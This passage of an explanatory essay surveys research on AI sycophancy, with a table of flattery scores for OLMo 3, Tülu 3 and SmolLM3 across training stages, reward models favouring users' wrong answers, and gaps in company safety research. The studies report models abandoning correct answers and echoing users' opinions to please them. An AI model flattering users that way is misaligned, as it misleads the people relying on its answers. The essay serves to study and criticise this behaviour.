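Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) considered flattery a problem for the whole industry, but the industry consists of companies with something to sell, so models from an organisation with nothing to sell are a better test. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its models at each stage of training, and independent researchers have measured how much the models flatter.

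*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested two Ai2 models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and one from the company Hugging Face, SmolLM3. Three separate tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, whether it agrees with a user's stated opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Higher scores mean more flattery.

| Test | Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
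|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
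| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Models from Ai2, the non-profit, flatter about as much as the company's, and OLMo 3 flatters more on all three tests. Preference training raised the flattery score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and all four were Ai2 models. Most of the flattery was present before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look first at the text and example answers they train on, rather than blaming the people who compare answers.

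These models are much smaller than ChatGPT, and their developers used newer methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The developers also didn't train them on thumbs-up clicks from millions of users. The results therefore don't contradict OpenAI's account of its own update. The Ai2 models aren't entirely free of commercial influence either, since Tülu 3 starts from a base model made by Meta.

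Earlier studies disagreed about when flattery appears. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that this is partly because those studies counted only how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a model considers the right answer eight times as likely as a certain wrong one, and a user's remark multiplies the wrong answer's relative likelihood by five. The right answer still leads, 8 to 5. If the model had started at 3 to 1, the same remark would have changed its answer. A model that starts out more confident in the right answer can therefore look less suggestible even though a user's remarks shift its probabilities just as much.

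Yao and colleagues found two kinds of flattery in 13 versions of models from the non-profit Ai2 and several companies. All the base models gave weight to a claim included in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected afterwards. Every model with further training gave in to these objections more often than its base model, whether Ai2 or a company had trained it.

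The reward models show the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often several of them favoured a user's wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. On one set of maths questions, Ai2's model did so 76% of the time, compared with 51% for a model of the same size from Skywork, a commercial developer. Ai2's model also did worse on the other three sets.

People's comparisons push models toward flattery less strongly than the business-plan example suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but that ties are common and the largest differences often occur when agreeing is appropriate. Even a mild preference can have a large effect, however. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training increases flattery when flattering answers are overrepresented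 among the starting model's high-scoring answers.

A non-commercial inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback would very probably have had the same problem with flattery. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in 2017 by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes cancel out as the comparisons accumulate, but people's shared liking for agreement doesn't, whoever pays for the research. The fact that a company made a chatbot is therefore very little evidence that the chatbot flatters its users, though it is better evidence about what the company will do if flattery turns out to be popular.

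### What companies study

The tests that OpenAI ran on its update may all have been accurate, but none of them measured flattery. If companies also leave such problems out of their published research, readers could be misled even if every paper is sound.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for gaps of this kind in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers as being about safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with high-risk uses of AI. If half of a paper's authors worked at an institution, that institution got credit for half a paper.

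The companies' safety research concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Few papers dealt with what happens once people are using the models. The high-risk areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These shares are the paper's counts divided by each group's total.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
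| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

The share of papers on false statements and coding errors was twice as large at companies as at universities, perhaps because customers complain about those problems. Both groups neglected flattery and persuasion equally, and none of the papers covered addiction or the risks of people forming relationships with chatbots. Overall, companies devoted 16% of their research to safety, compared with 12% at universities.

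Universities may neglect these subjects because the companies hold the records of what people ask chatbots and how they respond. If so, the companies' control of the data creates the same gap in both groups' research, and comparing the groups doesn't show that commercial interests matter less than Strauss and colleagues suggest. Strauss and colleagues also blame a non-commercial motive, a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms.

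The counts are rough. The search for medical papers relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed many studies of diagnosis. It also couldn't find work that companies don't publish. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of its pre-release checks.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee gave one reason such work might stay unpublished. He said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". He spoke anonymously, so readers can't check his account. If he is right, some researchers may never begin a study because they expect the company to block the paper, and a count of publications would miss this effect.

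Companies also fund research outside their own labs. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 to identify their funders. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2% before 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, the median industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none.

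Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it tends to cite other industry-funded research. But by their own measure, this tendency was even stronger among papers with other funding and papers with no funding. The ten fields that industry-funded papers cited most received 77% of their citations, only slightly more than the corresponding 75% and 72% for the other two groups. The study shows that company-funded work gets a lot of attention, but it is much weaker evidence that company funding narrows what researchers study.

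Donors can also influence which questions researchers study. Transformer says the AI safety field depends heavily on a few funders with similar ideas, and discloses that one of them is its own main funder. It quotes a critic who attributes a surge of research into the inner workings of models partly to the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. So moving safety research out of companies would change who sets the agenda, but wouldn't necessarily broaden it.

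### What the US Navy wanted to know about the sea

The historian Naomi Oreskes describes a similar case in *Science on a Mission* (2021). During the Cold War, the US Navy paid for much of American oceanography. It needed to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it wanted to know how sound travels through water, how temperature varies with depth, and what the seabed looks like. Oceanographers learned a great deal about these subjects. Navy funding didn't make their measurements wrong, and the Navy had good reason to want them accurate, since an error in a chart could sink a submarine.

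These scientists paid much less attention to the sea as a place where things live. Oreskes argues that they came to think of it mainly as something for sound and submarines to move through. This gap in their research caused trouble in the 1990s, when oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the Pacific by sending loud, low-pitched sounds across it. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so they could work out the temperature from the travel times. Biologists and environmental groups worried that the noise would harm whales, and there wasn't enough research to tell whether it would.

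AI companies, like the Navy, need accurate answers to many of their own questions. A company that fools itself about whether its model writes working code will lose customers. This is less reassuring for published safety tests, because a company can gain from persuading others that its product is safe even if it isn't.

### Why each result can still be sound

Choosing which questions to study is different from choosing which results to publish. The source that published one pass from ten tests chose it after seeing all the results. If a source instead chooses a question without knowing the answer and publishes whatever it finds, each result is as good as it would be from anyone else. For example, there is no reason to trust the Navy less about the speed of sound because it didn't fund research on whales.

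The mistake is to treat the collection of results as complete. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot could harm people in 20 different ways, and that its maker tests for five of them, correctly finds no problem, and publishes a paper on each. If each of the other 15 has an independent 10% chance of being serious, there is a 79% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.9^15). Someone who concludes from the five papers that the chatbot is safe will probably be wrong, even though every paper is right.

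Repeating the five tests or registering them in advance wouldn't help. Somebody has to test for the other 15, and in AI that often requires data that only the company has. This is why Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to records of how people use their models. The group would itself benefit from this access, but it is hard to see how else an outsider could find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

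It can be difficult to tell whether a company is choosing which questions to study or which results to publish. A company that avoids studying emotional reliance because it has no use for the answer leaves a gap in the research. If it avoids the subject because a private trial went badly, it is hiding a result, and readers should be more suspicious of the studies it does publish.

### Whether safety research helps the companies too much

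Some people who worry about AI argue that safety researchers shouldn't work for the leading companies. In their view, the research makes powerful models easier to sell, attracts idealistic recruits, and lets a company present itself as the responsible one in a race it is helping to speed up. This is an objection to doing the research, and it doesn't imply that the methods fail. It is most worrying if RLHF works well, because an ineffective method wouldn't have helped companies sell chatbots.

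A commenter on Christiano's essay framed part of the argument as a dilemma. Either companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and the safety researchers who worked on it achieved nothing, or companies wouldn't have, and the researchers sped up dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way can matter even if it was going to happen eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is a fair answer to the first half of the dilemma, but developing RLHF sooner would also bring any harm sooner.

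The disagreement is largely about the size of the harm. Another commenter thought ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI, out of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion invested in 2023. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, and that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days. These are guesses, and he has an obvious reason to hope the numbers are small. He also argued that holding back RLHF would have made people underestimate AI for longer, then face faster progress later with less time to prepare. One reader pointed out that this argument depends on nobody using the delay to slow down deliberately.

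The other common reply is that companies are safer with worried people inside them, who can see what is happening, influence their colleagues and warn the public if necessary. The GPT-4o update only partly supports this, because employees noticed the problem before the release but the company overruled them. However, OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests, which it could hardly have done without people to run them and managers willing to listen. Someone considering such a job would do well to ask what happened the last time the safety staff objected to a release.

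The argument is weaker against using RLHF now, because the companies already have it and a university that refused to use it would not slow anyone down. But greatly improving RLHF at a university would still give the companies a better product.
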